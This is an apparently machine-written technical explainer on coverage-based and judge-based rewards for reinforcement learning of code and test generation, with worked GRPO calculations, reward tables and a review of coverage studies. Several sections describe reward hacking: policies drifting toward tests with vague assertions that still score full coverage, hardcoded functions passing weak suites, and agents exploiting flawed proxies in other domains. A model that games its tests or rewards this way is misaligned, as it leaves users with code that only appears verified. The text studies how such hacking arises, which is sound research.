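# Coverage metrics and quality judgements in reward signals for code generation

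## Code, tests and rewards: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts rather than on examples that people have written for it to copy. The model, called the *policy*, receives a task, such as writing a function that calculates a delivery fee, and produces one complete attempt, called a *rollout*. A scorer then gives the attempt a number, the *reward*. The scorer may be a program that runs the code against tests, or a person or another model that reads the code and judges it. Training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest version, the policy is never shown a worked solution, so during this training it learns about good code only through the reward.

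Code suits reward-based training because a computer can run it and record what happens. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and finds that rewards based on execution (whether the program compiles and passes its tests) remain the most common, while rewards based on human or model preferences are growing fastest. Designers want both because a program can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or hard for other engineers to understand.

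### How a score changes the model

A common training method for this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The policy attempts the same task several times, the scorer grades each attempt, and the method compares the attempts with one another. Suppose four attempts earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, so they sit at −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3 relative to their group. The original recipe then divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.22 here:

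advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

That gives advantages of roughly −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four gives a standard deviation of 0.26 and shrinks the outer advantages to ±1.16. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified form that only subtracts the mean. In each case, a positive advantage makes the policy more likely to produce that text again, and a negative one makes it less likely. To keep the steps small, a clip limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

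A reward of 0.6 counts in an attempt's favour only when the group's average is lower; in a group averaging 0.9, it would count against the attempt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 produce exactly the same advantages as the original four, so a difference of 0.02 can affect the policy as much as a difference of 0.2. If every attempt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, which, as *RePO* (2025) points out, happens most on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often needs many samples per task because the advantage only compares an attempt with others at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 samples per question, and Huang and colleagues drew eight per function.

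Plain GRPO also assigns a single advantage to the whole attempt. If the policy writes a file of three tests, one excellent and two useless, all three get the same credit.

### A small function and four ways to test it

A delivery-fee function is small enough to check by hand:

```python
def fee(weight, member):
    total = 5
    if weight > 10:
        total += 3
    if member:
        total -= 2
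    return total
```

The fee starts at 5, rises by 3 for a parcel weighing more than 10, and falls by 2 for a member. The body has six executable lines and two decisions. Each decision can be true or false, so there are four branch outcomes. For now, we treat this version as the *reference implementation*, the program that everyone assumes to be correct.

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) says that a test needs a setup, an input, and an oracle that judges the resulting behaviour. In everyday unit tests, the oracle is usually an *assertion*, a line that compares what the program did with what it should have done. For example, `assert fee(12, True) == 6` calls the fee function for a member with a heavy parcel and fails unless the answer is 6. A *test suite* is a collection of tests. Here are four for the fee function.

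| Suite | Calls | Assertions | Line coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, True), (3, False) | each result is not None | 100% | 100% |
| B | (12, True) | result is 6 | 100% | 50% |
| C | (12, True), (3, False) | results are 6 and 5 | 100% | 100% |
| D | (12, True), (3, False), (10, False) | results are 6, 5 and 5 | 100% | 100% |

*Line coverage* is the share of executable lines that run at least once when the test suite runs. The single call (12, True) runs all six, because both conditions hold and the program enters both indented lines. *Branch coverage* is the share of decision outcomes that the suite exercises. The same call exercises only two of the four, because it never makes `weight > 10` or `member` false. Line coverage doesn't detect this gap because the false outcomes have no lines of their own in this function. Adding the call (3, False) exercises both false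 outcomes.

Neither number depends on the assertions. Suite A makes the same two calls as suite C and has the same coverage, but it would pass even if the function returned a fee of 600 or −40. It fails only if the function crashes or returns nothing. Huang and colleagues use the same kind of assertion, `f(x) is not None`, to illustrate how a test can execute much of a function while barely distinguishing correct from faulty behaviour.

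Suite D costs one more call than C and gains no coverage over it. What it adds is the boundary. If a programmer types `>=` where the function has `>`, a non-member's parcel of exactly 10 costs 8 instead of 5, and D is the only one of the four suites to fail. (Deliberately planting slips like this one and counting how many a suite catches gives a different measure, the *mutation score*.)

Even D tests only two of the four combinations of weight and membership: a heavy parcel for a member and a light parcel for a non-member. It never tests a heavy parcel for a non-member or a light parcel for a member. Full branch coverage requires only that each decision go both ways at least once, which is much weaker than requiring every combination of decisions.

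### Two places where coverage enters

A policy might be learning to write tests, or it might be learning to write programs, and coverage does a different job in each.

Suppose the task is to write tests for `fee`. Each rollout is then a suite like A or D, and a tool can quickly run it against the reference implementation and measure its coverage, which can serve directly as the reward. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small test-writing model with GRPO in this way, rewarding a passing suite according to its branch coverage. *CovR* (2026) describes a similar reward, average code coverage, for the testbenches that engineers use to check hardware designs. When coverage is the reward, the policy learns to produce more of whatever raises it.

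Now reverse the task. The policy reads a description of the delivery fee and must write the function, while someone else's tests decide the reward. Here nobody needs to pay for coverage at all, yet it still matters, because it limits what a pass can show. If suite B does the grading, this program earns full marks:

```python
def fee(weight, member):
    return 6
```

B never tried a light parcel or a non-member, so nothing in its result bears on them. A better-covered suite shuts out that particular program, since C and D both demand a 5 for the call (3, False). But this one passes all four suites:

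```python
def fee(weight, member):
    return 6 if weight > 10 else 5
```

This program ignores membership. A heavy parcel sent by a non-member costs 6 when it should cost 8, and a light one sent by a member costs 5 when it should cost 3. Measuring D's coverage on this wrong program doesn't expose the problem either. D reaches 100% line and branch coverage because it exercises both outcomes of the program's only decision, and a coverage tool can't report the missing membership discount as unreached code. Low coverage of the reference implementation is therefore good evidence that a pass means little, but high coverage removes only one reason for doubt. Huang and colleagues recall Dijkstra's observation that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, which applies fully to a reward based on passed tests.

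The two arrangements can also be combined. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote unit tests that supplied the reward for training a separate 14-billion-parameter model. The gains were comparable to those from ground-truth labels. This is encouraging for anyone short of hand-written tests, but Liang and colleagues point out that the test writer's own main training relied on tasks with ground-truth unit tests. The second model can also make mistakes without losing reward if the first model's tests don't check for them.

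### What a quality judgement adds

Coverage measures only whether the code ran. A *quality judgement* is an overall assessment of code or tests by a person or model that reads them. Designers can obtain one from people, from a written list of criteria (a rubric), or from a language model acting as judge. For tests, a reader's most important check is whether they match the written requirement.

Suppose the delivery company's rules put the surcharge on parcels weighing "10 or more", and the programmer who wrote `weight > 10` got it wrong. Suite D then contains a test checking that a non-member's parcel of exactly 10 costs 5. The test passes and the suite's coverage is perfect, but the test would fail if someone corrected the program. No measurement taken by running tests against the original program would reveal the mistake, because the program itself is the standard of comparison. A reader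 who had the company's rules would spot the conflict.

Liang and colleagues make the same point with a function that must return a sorted copy of a list while leaving the original unchanged. A suite can check the sorted result and run every line without detecting that the function has rearranged the original. They also describe the opposite error, in which a test checks for something the requirement doesn't specify, such as a particular order among tied items. That test will reject legitimate programs. If it were used as a grader, it would teach a policy to reproduce an incidental detail of one implementation. A suite therefore has to accept correct programs as well as reject incorrect ones, and coverage doesn't measure whether it does either.

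Maintainers also need to be able to understand the tests. When someone eventually changes the fee and a test fails, an engineer will have to decide whether the change or the test is wrong. A name like `test_weight_of_exactly_10_has_no_surcharge` lets the engineer decide quickly. The same assertion inside `test_3`, among a dozen unexplained numbers, gives the same coverage but can take an afternoon to work out.

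Tests can also be redundant. Adding (4, False) and (5, False) to suite D would give it two more passing tests but almost no new information, and each extra test takes time to run and review and has to change whenever the rules do. Huang and colleagues studied a random sample of 100 Python functions to look for a rule of thumb for how many tests are enough, such as more tests for longer functions. The point at which further tests stopped catching many more planted faults was three tests for the median function, but it ranged from one to fourteen and had no significant association with the number of lines or the complexity of the control flow.

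Readers disagree, and a model used as a judge has its own blind spots. A quality judgement takes more into account than coverage does, but it is harder to repeat and audit. In training it also becomes a single number, which the policy will learn to increase as it would any other reward.

### Misspecified rewards and reward hacking

Coverage and judges' scores are both *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for something the designer wants but can't measure directly. Real tasks have many aims, often in conflict, so designers fall back on whatever is easier to measure or optimise, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) observe in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. For example, a tool can compute a test suite's branch coverage, but not whether the suite will catch a future bug.

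*Reward misspecification* is a flaw in the proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define it as a failure to preserve the true objective's ranking of the outputs. Line coverage gives all four suites 100%, so it can't distinguish them, and a GRPO group of these four would have advantages of zero. Branch coverage is worse because it ranks A above B. Its rewards are 1, 0.5, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.875, so suites A, C and D are each 0.125 above the mean and B is 0.375 below it. Training would push the policy toward A as hard as toward D, and away from B. A does have the small advantage that it would notice a crash on a light parcel, but a designer who wants tests that catch wrong fees would surely take B, because it checks an actual fee and A doesn't.

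*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal test for this kind of reversal. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the proxy ranks some pair of policies one way and the true reward ranks them the opposite way. Its example is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen. Roughly, a proxy that leaves things out is still unhackable if all the omissions together matter less than any single thing it counts. Coverage leaves out a test's assertions, which is a very large omission.

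Training on a misspecified reward formula can lead to *reward hacking*, which Pan and colleagues describe as behaviour that games the reward. The policy gets more reward by exploiting the flaw, without serving the reward's purpose. This requires no intent. If vague assertions get as much reward as exact ones, and exact assertions are more likely to be wrong, ordinary training can push the policy toward suites like A.

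Pan and colleagues showed that optimizing a proxy reward can lower the true reward. They built nine misspecified rewards across a traffic simulator, a model of pandemic policy, a blood-glucose controller and an Atari game, and trained agents on each. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In one traffic case, the proxy was average speed and the real aim was a short commute. Small models let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones held it on the ramp indefinitely, which kept the other cars moving fast and left its passengers stuck. In the Atari game, a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible worked well enough because the agents that survived longest also picked up points, though a few agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. None of these tasks involves code, so we can't use the five-in-nine figure to estimate how often a coverage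 reward will go wrong. But the results show that a flaw in a reward doesn't prove that a model has exploited it.

Designers generally can't avoid the problem by finding a flawless proxy. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies that choose their actions with some randomness, every pair of reward functions has reversals unless one of them is constant. The result is deliberately conservative because it concerns only whether a bad pair of policies exists, not whether training would ever move from one to the other. Testing for that takes an experiment and a threshold for what counts as hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that hacking has occurred when training on the proxy leaves the policy with a lower true reward than some base policy had. By that standard, a model that goes from writing suites like C to writing suites like A has hacked its reward, but one that goes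 from writing tests that don't run to writing suites like A has not, although both earn the same score for branch coverage.

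## Using coverage as the reward

A short pipeline turns a generated test suite into a coverage reward, and small choices in it change what the policy learns.

### From a test file to a number

Shi and colleagues show one example from their training. The task is to count how many times a pupil would carry a 1 when adding two numbers. The policy is given the problem and a working solution, and it replies with a block of Python containing three tests: 123 + 456 needs no carries, 555 + 555 needs three, and 123 + 594 needs one. The scorer first checks the reply's form: the tests must be in a final code block, and the code must parse into a syntax tree (the structure Python builds before it runs anything) with at least one test class. It then runs the tests on the solution and records coverage. All three tests pass in 0.02 seconds, and all 13 statements run. The reply gets 1 for its form and 1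 for its coverage, a total reward of 2.

A test with a wrong expected result still runs the program, so the designer has to decide whether its coverage counts. *TESTEVAL* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 210 Python programs, counts it. GPT-4o covered 98.65% of the lines with 20 tests per program, although only 53% of its tests had correct assertions. This is a fair measure of how much code a model can reach, but as a reward it would not reward the policy for getting the expected results right. The two reward designs described below count coverage only when the tests pass.

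Designers like coverage rewards because nobody has to write reference tests or rate anything, and a deterministic suite gets the same score every time. Coverage also takes a range of values. If every suite in a GRPO group passes, a pass/fail reward gives them all an advantage of zero, but coverage can still separate a suite that runs little of the program from one that runs much of it.

Scoring coverage takes much less effort than human review, but it can slow down test runs. In *COVERUP*, Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger (2024) report an overhead of up to 260% for coverage.py, a common Python tool, and almost no overhead for their own tool, SlipCover. The scores can also be coarse. Any single call to the delivery-fee function exercises two of its four branch outcomes, so a passing suite can only score 50%, 75% or 100%.

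### PyTester's reward, term by term

Coverage rewards predate language models that write tests. *The Integration of Machine Learning into Automated Test Generation* (2022), a review, lists agents from 2018 onward that explored Android apps and received rewards for reaching new app states. It also lists work that used code coverage to reward the generation of unit-test inputs.

Takerngsaksiri, Charakorn and colleagues (2024), in *PyTester*, brought the idea to a language model with 770 million parameters. Their policy sees only a written description of a function and must write tests before any code exists. The scorer has a correct solution, which the policy never sees. After ordinary fine-tuning on existing tests, they trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization, an older relative of GRPO. In its fullest version, the reward works like this:

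| Result of the generated tests | Points |
|---|---|
| They don't parse | −2 |
| They parse but crash | −1 |
| They run but an assertion fails | −0.3 |
| They all pass | +2, plus line coverage rescaled to between 0 and 2 |

The reward also includes the usual drift penalty. The penalties are graded, so a near miss loses less reward than gibberish. This gives a weak policy some direction before it can write a passing test.

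Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tried seven combinations of these terms, and the best one didn't use them all. It deducted 2 points for tests that didn't parse, added up to 2 points for coverage when every test passed, and gave 0 when the tests parsed but didn't all pass. With it, the share of outputs in which every test passed rose from 36% to 84%, and average line coverage rose from 34% to 81%.

The coverage term seems to have contributed little to that, since a version rewarded only for code that parses reached 79% coverage. In both versions, and in the model before reinforcement learning, average coverage is about 96% of the pass rate, which is what we would expect if failing outputs count as zero and passing ones cover nearly everything. Training therefore seems to have raised coverage mainly by producing more outputs that pass. A version rewarded for coverage without the separate syntax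 penalty had the highest coverage, 82%, but its mutation score was 56%, compared with 61% for the winner.

### CVeDRL's reward

Shi and colleagues used a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and gave it the code as well as the problem. Their basic reward adds a score for form to a score for execution:

| Result | Form | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong form | −1 | not run | −1 |
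| Tests crash | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| An assertion fails | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| All tests pass | +1 | branch coverage, 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |

Passing matters more than coverage here. Going from a failed assertion to a pass with no coverage raises the reward by 1.5, while going from no coverage to full coverage raises it by only 1. For the fee function, suite B has a single correct assertion and 50% branch coverage, and earns 1.5. Suite D earns 2, but would earn −0.5 if one fee were miscalculated.

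The policy trained on this reward favoured "happy-path" tests, which use ordinary inputs, and missed many boundary conditions. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a reward that diminishes at high coverage. But the reward is linear, so the last tenth of coverage earns 0.10, the same as the first. The policy probably missed these conditions because coverage gets harder to increase. One ordinary input may run half a program, while the last branch may need an empty list or a negative number, and each additional test risks a wrong expected result, which would forfeit the suite's entire reward.

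Their remedy is to make coverage worth more as it rises. They present the formula as an empirical choice, but it can be derived from a simple requirement. Let *c* be coverage, and let the slope of the reward grow exponentially, as *k*·e^(α*c*), where α controls how quickly it steepens. Adding up that slope from 0 to *c* gives (*k*/α)(e^(α*c*) − 1), which is zero when coverage is zero. If full coverage is still to earn 1, *k* must equal α/(e^α − 1), and the result is

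shaped reward = (e^(α*c*) − 1) ÷ (e^α − 1)

When α is close to zero, this is almost the same as the linear reward. The list of training settings gives no value for α, so the 3 used here is only an illustration:

| Branch coverage | Linear reward | Shaped reward, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last tenth of coverage is now worth 0.27 instead of 0.10, and the first tenth is worth less than 0.02.

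GRPO compares attempts with one another, so the shaped reward affects training by changing the spacing between rewards. For three passing suites with coverage of 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the advantages are about −1.39, +0.46 and +0.93 under the linear reward, and −1.34, +0.27 and +1.07 under the shaped one. The gap between the two best suites grows from 0.46 to 0.80, so training pushes the policy more strongly toward the suite that reaches the last branch.

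### Weighting by difficulty

Coverage is known only after the tests have run, and it doesn't show whether the program was hard to test. Shi and colleagues therefore calculate a difficulty score, *D*, from the text of each program in advance. The score combines two measures. The first is Halstead difficulty, which rises with the number of different operators and with how often the program reuses its variables and constants. The second comes from the Maintainability Index, a formula that combines a program's size, branching and comments. They rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1, multiply them and take the square root, so *D* is high only for code that is both hard to read and hard to maintain.

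A passing suite then receives its shaped coverage multiplied by (1 + *D*) as its reward, and a failed assertion receives a penalty of 2 − *D* instead of 1.5. On an easy function with *D* = 0.2, the reward for full coverage is 1.2 and the penalty for a failed assertion is 1.8. On a hard function with *D* = 0.8, the reward is 1.8 and the penalty is 1.2. The aim is to make the policy put more effort into complicated code.

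GRPO cancels part of this weighting. All the attempts in a group are for the same program, so they share the same *D*. If all of them pass, multiplying their coverage rewards by 1.2 or by 1.8 makes no difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor. The weighting matters only in mixed groups, where a higher *D* moves a failed assertion further from a crash and relatively closer to a pass.

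### What the ablation found

Shi and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the reward removed and tested it on MBPP+ and HumanEval+, two sets of short Python problems. Pass rate here is the share of generated tests that the reference implementation passes.

| Reward | MBPP+ pass rate | MBPP+ branch coverage | HumanEval+ pass rate | HumanEval+ branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 83.68% | 97.37% | 85.94% | 97.53% |
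| No exponential shaping | 79.96% | 92.14% | 84.14% | 94.55% |
| No difficulty weighting | 71.42% | 96.75% | 79.15% | 97.41% |
| Neither | 69.47% | 89.79% | 68.13% | 94.83% |
| Neither, and no reward for form | 51.53% | 85.11% | 41.99% | 92.41% |

Removing the shaping mostly lowers coverage, by about five points on MBPP+ and three on HumanEval+. Removing the difficulty weighting hardly affects coverage but lowers the pass rate by 12 and 7 points, respectively. Requiring the reply to have the right form improves results a lot on its own, as it did for PyTester.

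These results are hard to reconcile with the training settings, which list two rollouts per prompt. With only two rewards, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the better attempt +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart the rewards were. (Using the sample standard deviation gives ±0.71 instead, which is also constant.) The shaping and the difficulty weighting change the distances between rewards but almost never their order, so under the published formulas neither should have changed the training signal. Yet the table shows large gains from both. The runs may have used bigger groups or a different normalisation. Some of the differences may also be ordinary variation between training runs, since the table gives only one figure per setting, with no spread. The trained model clearly writes better tests than the one it started from, but the ablation is weak evidence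 that the exponential curve is the reason.

### Choosing among candidate programs

Shi and colleagues built the test writer to pick out good programs. Another model writes up to 100 solutions to a problem, the test writer produces 100 suites, and the solution that passes the most suites is chosen. On MBPP+, this raised the share of problems that GPT-4o-mini solved from 71.32% to 76.93%. For the weaker Llama 3 8B on HumanEval+, the share rose from 53.43% to 72.14%. Tests from the same 0.6-billion-parameter test writer before this training raised it only to 55.75%, and tests from CodeRM, a model 13 times as large, raised it to 72.13%. Across three benchmarks and four program writers, the small model came first in ten of twelve comparisons, often by a few tenths of a point. All four program writers are old by 2026 standards, and stronger ones make fewer easy mistakes for tests to catch.

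A short calculation explains why both correct assertions and coverage matter for this job. Let *p* be the probability that a test's expected result is right, and *c* the average branch coverage. A correct program passes the test with probability *p*. An incorrect one fails if the test reaches the faulty branch and has the right expected result, so it passes with probability of about 1 − *pc*. Passing is evidence that a program is correct only if correct programs pass more often than incorrect ones:

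*p* > 1 − *pc*, or *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

With 50% coverage, more than two-thirds of the expected results must be right for a pass to be informative, while with full coverage just over half is enough. Voting over many suites then magnifies a small margin. For GPT-4o-mini's programs on HumanEval+, Shi and colleagues estimate that the vote needs 71 suites when 70% of assertions are right, but only 21 when 85% are.

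The calculation uses average coverage as the probability of reaching the fault and assumes that a valid assertion on a faulty branch always exposes the fault. The second assumption fails for Suite A because its assertions are valid but too vague to expose a wrong fee.

### Rewarding only newly covered code

A reward for total coverage does not penalize extra tests, provided that they pass. *MIST-RL* (2026) links such rewards to "test bloat", in which models write redundant tests for easy targets. The alternative is a marginal reward, which counts only what each test adds to the previous ones. *MIST-RL* uses a marginal reward that counts newly detected mutants instead of newly covered code.

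In suite D, the calls come in the order (12, True), (3, False), (10, False). The first exercises two of the four branch outcomes and earns 0.5. The second exercises the other two and earns another 0.5, so the third earns nothing, even though it is the suite's only boundary test. The credit depends on the order. If (10, False) came second, it would earn the 0.5 and (3, False) would earn nothing. The marginal rewards always add up to the suite's total coverage, so they add no information for a method that gives one reward to the whole suite. They help only if training assigns credit to individual tests or subtracts a penalty for each one.

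Marginal rewards are a more natural fit for an agent that sends inputs one at a time. *Reinforcement Learning-Based REST API Testing with Multi-Coverage* (2024) trains an agent to send requests to a web service. A request that runs no new lines gets no coverage reward. The reward for new lines is small at first, when almost any request finds some, and larger once the gains fall below half the average of the first 100 requests. This serves much the same purpose as the exponential curve, but the reward depends on how hard it has become to find new lines, not on the percentage covered. *ReFuzz* (2025) uses a marginal reward to choose stored tests for a computer processor. It distinguishes everything a test covers by itself (standalone coverage) from what it adds to the total (incremental coverage), and learns which tests add most at each level of total coverage.

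### Why coverage suits fuzzing

*ReFuzz* is about *fuzzing*, which means running a system on huge numbers of generated inputs in the hope that one will make it crash or misbehave. The main weakness of coverage as a reward for unit tests is that it ignores whether the test checks anything. This matters much less in fuzzing, because a crash can be noticed without an assertion. A fuzzer needs to reach code it hasn't yet run, and coverage measures whether it does.

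*From Coverage to Causes* (2025) examined 19 fuzzers, mostly for JavaScript engines, the programs that run scripts in a browser, and found that 15 use coverage as guidance. One of them, CovRL-Fuzz, uses it as the main reward for training a language model that alters scripts. Masud and colleagues explain that CovRL-Fuzz gives more reward for rarely covered regions and penalises invalid inputs to keep the model from mostly producing scripts that the engine rejects at once.

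New coverage becomes rare as a fuzzer progresses, and a policy learns little during long stretches without reward. *HiFuzz* (2026), which generates test programs for processors, measures each improvement in coverage against a moving baseline and adds a bonus for code that differs from what the policy has written before. The policy can get this bonus without reaching new coverage, so it still receives some signal between discoveries.

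Coverage is seldom enough by itself, even for fuzzing. *From Coverage to Causes* calls relying only on coverage inefficient and notes that many fuzzers combine it with other techniques. Some fuzzers run the same script in two ways that should give the same result and report any difference, which can expose a wrong answer that causes no crash. For tests in general, Masud and colleagues recommend a reward based mainly on execution results, with coverage added where exploration matters. For unit tests, Huang and colleagues give coverage no weight because they consider it a weaker version of the mutation score.

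### Coverage in the prompt instead of the reward

Coverage can also guide a model without training it. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger built a system that measures the coverage of a project's existing tests, finds the functions with gaps, and describes those gaps in a prompt, such as that line 19 of a file does not execute when tested. The model writes a test, and the system runs it and keeps it if it passes and raises coverage. Otherwise, the system prompts the model again with a description of the problem. Using GPT-4o on open-source Python projects, the system reached 80% line and branch coverage on the median module, against 47% for CodaMosa, an earlier system that repeatedly mutates tests to raise coverage and asks a language model for a new one when progress stalls. Nearly 40% of the successful tests came from follow-up prompts.

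Letting a model run its test and try again seems to matter more than telling it which line to cover. Wang and colleagues gave 16 models a target line and a single attempt, and 12 of them did at most five percentage points better than when they weren't told the target. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A system that always targets the next uncovered line can still get stuck. Some code becomes reachable only after several setup steps, such as creating an application, configuring it and opening a request, and those steps may add no coverage on their own. Amayuelas, Laakom and colleagues (2026) call such a sequence a corridor in *Planning to Explore*. A marginal coverage reward has the same problem, because it gives no credit for steps that add no coverage.

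The method gives the model a map of the branches found so far, and the model proposes three different plans, each a sequence of three test scripts. The model then estimates how many new branches each plan will reach and how many more it will make reachable later. A plan's score is the first estimate plus half the second, so estimates of 12 and 20 give a score of 22. The system runs the plan with the highest score. When every method had 24 script executions, this one found 40% to 77% more branches than a greedy strategy across two benchmarks and three language models. In the main application module of Flask, a Python web framework, it reached 182 branches, while the simpler methods stayed at 2.

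The look-ahead explains only a little of the gain. In an ablation with Gemini 3 Flash, the method found an average of 49 branches per module with the coverage map alone. Asking for different kinds of plan raised that to 68, and scoring the plans raised it to 72. Ignoring the estimate of later branches reduced coverage by about 2.5 branches. The method also needs extra calls to the model for scoring, and its scripts fail more often. With Gemini 3 Flash on Amayuelas and colleagues' new benchmark, 71% ran without error, compared with 83% for the greedy strategy. CVeDRL's reward would have penalised those failures, but here a failed script uses only one of the 24 executions and may still have discovered new branches.

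The system in *COVERUP* selects for coverage without changing the model's weights. It keeps tests that pass and raise coverage, so a test with a weak assertion can get through. But keeping that test doesn't make the model more likely to write another like it, as a reward would. The model doesn't learn from the good tests either, so the system has to repeat the whole conversation for every new function.

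## Why coverage misleads once a model is trained on it

Low coverage is a bad sign, but software engineers have long disagreed about whether high coverage means the tests are good. Their evidence is the natural place to look before using coverage as a reward, but it comes from test suites that no model had been trained to write.

### Coverage and faults in ordinary test suites

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large Java systems, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code. From each system's developer-written tests, they drew 1,000 random subsets of each size, 31,000 in total. The sizes were 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on, up to 3,000 where a system had enough tests. They measured each subset's coverage and the share of mutants it detected, where a mutant is a copy of the program with one small planted fault. They excluded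 mutants that the developers' full suite missed (up to 35% of a system's mutants), assuming that these behave exactly like the original program.

The results are given as Kendall's τ, which is the share of suite pairs in which the suite with higher coverage also detects more mutants, minus the share in which it detects fewer. A τ of 1 means the rankings by coverage and by mutants detected always agree, 0.5 means they agree on three pairs out of four, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

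When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the suites, the correlation between coverage and fault detection (τ) was between 0.79 and 0.95 in every project. But a suite with more tests usually runs more code and detects more faults, so size alone could produce a high correlation. Comparing only suites of the same size always lowered τ, typically to a low to moderate level. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful.

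They also measured the share of faults each suite detected in the code it ran. This is more relevant to a policy trained on coverage, whose tests will soon run nearly all the code. Among suites of the same size, this share generally had a low correlation with coverage. In HSQLDB, a database system, the correlation was −0.35 even when size was ignored, because the suites with higher coverage contained tests that ran a lot of code but detected few of the faults in it. Stricter kinds of coverage didn't help much either, since line and branch coverage ranked the suites almost identically (τ = 0.92).

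At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared different projects instead of different suites for the same project. Across 232 Java projects from GitHub, line coverage by the developers' own tests correlated strongly with the share of mutants those tests detected (τ = 0.82, R² = 0.94). For randomly generated tests, the figures were 0.54 and 0.72.

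The R² of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks because Gopinath and colleagues forced their regression line through zero, since a suite that runs nothing detects nothing. Judging by their published t-value of 59.88, this R² compares the line's errors with those from predicting zero for every project. The usual R² compares them with the errors from predicting the average, which is harder to beat. The τ of 0.82 is still high, though, and the two studies differ mostly because they compare suites with different ranges of coverage. Some of these projects test almost none of their code and others almost all of it, so they are easy to distinguish by coverage. Two random sets of 100 tests from the same project are much more alike.

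*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues, 2020) argues that studies of coverage and fault detection shouldn't control for test suite size by holding it constant. Developers don't write test suites by drawing a fixed number of tests at random from a pool. Coverage and size also rise together, so fixing one necessarily weakens the correlation between the other and fault detection.

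Chen and colleagues add a statistical objection to studies that record only whether a suite detects one particular real fault. In one example, 23 of 6,068 tests detect the fault, so a suite made of a random tenth of the tests detects it 91% of the time. Because so few suites miss the fault, even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only 0.56. This objection doesn't apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many mutants that each suite detected, but the objections to random sampling and fixed size do.

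So coverage does carry information about ordinary suites, and much of it comes from the fact that covering more code usually takes more tests.

### What selection does to a correlation

A simple model shows when a moderate correlation between coverage and quality is enough for increasing coverage to improve quality at least a little.

Suppose a suite's proxy score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Now take the suites that score 2 points above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average 1 of those points is quality and the other is luck. In general,

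real share of the excess = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

The share of the excess that is real equals the square of the ordinary correlation between the proxy and quality. With equal variances the correlation is 0.71, which corresponds to a moderate τ of 0.5. If the correlation were 0.3, the share would be only 9%.

Stricter selection on the proxy still brings more quality, because the share of the gain that is lost stays the same however strict the selection is. The suite with the best proxy score out of 10 has a true quality that is on average 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the best out of 100 averages 1.8. Selecting on quality itself would give 1.5 and 2.5. If coverage worked like this, it would be an inefficient but safe reward.

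The model rests on the assumptions that errors are random and that the suites always come from the same population. These are reasonable for filtering, which picks from existing suites. Training makes high-scoring suites more common, then samples the next batch from the changed policy. If a suite scored well because a vague assertion let it pass, the next batch will contain more vague assertions, and an error that was random at first becomes systematic.

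### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. The halving just described is an example of the mildest, which they call *regressional*.

An *extremal* failure occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. The suites that Inozemtseva and Holmes studied rarely reached very high coverage, so their correlations describe a range that a trained policy soon leaves. When Gopinath and colleagues looked only at projects with more than 80% line coverage, τ for the developers' suites fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and for branch coverage it fell from 0.77 to 0.36. Only 41 projects qualified, so these figures are rough. Gopinath and colleagues also recount an experiment in which Wei,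 Meyer and Oriol ran random tests on 14 Eiffel classes. Branch coverage and fault detection rose together at first, but then coverage levelled off while the tests kept finding faults, and the correlation became very weak.

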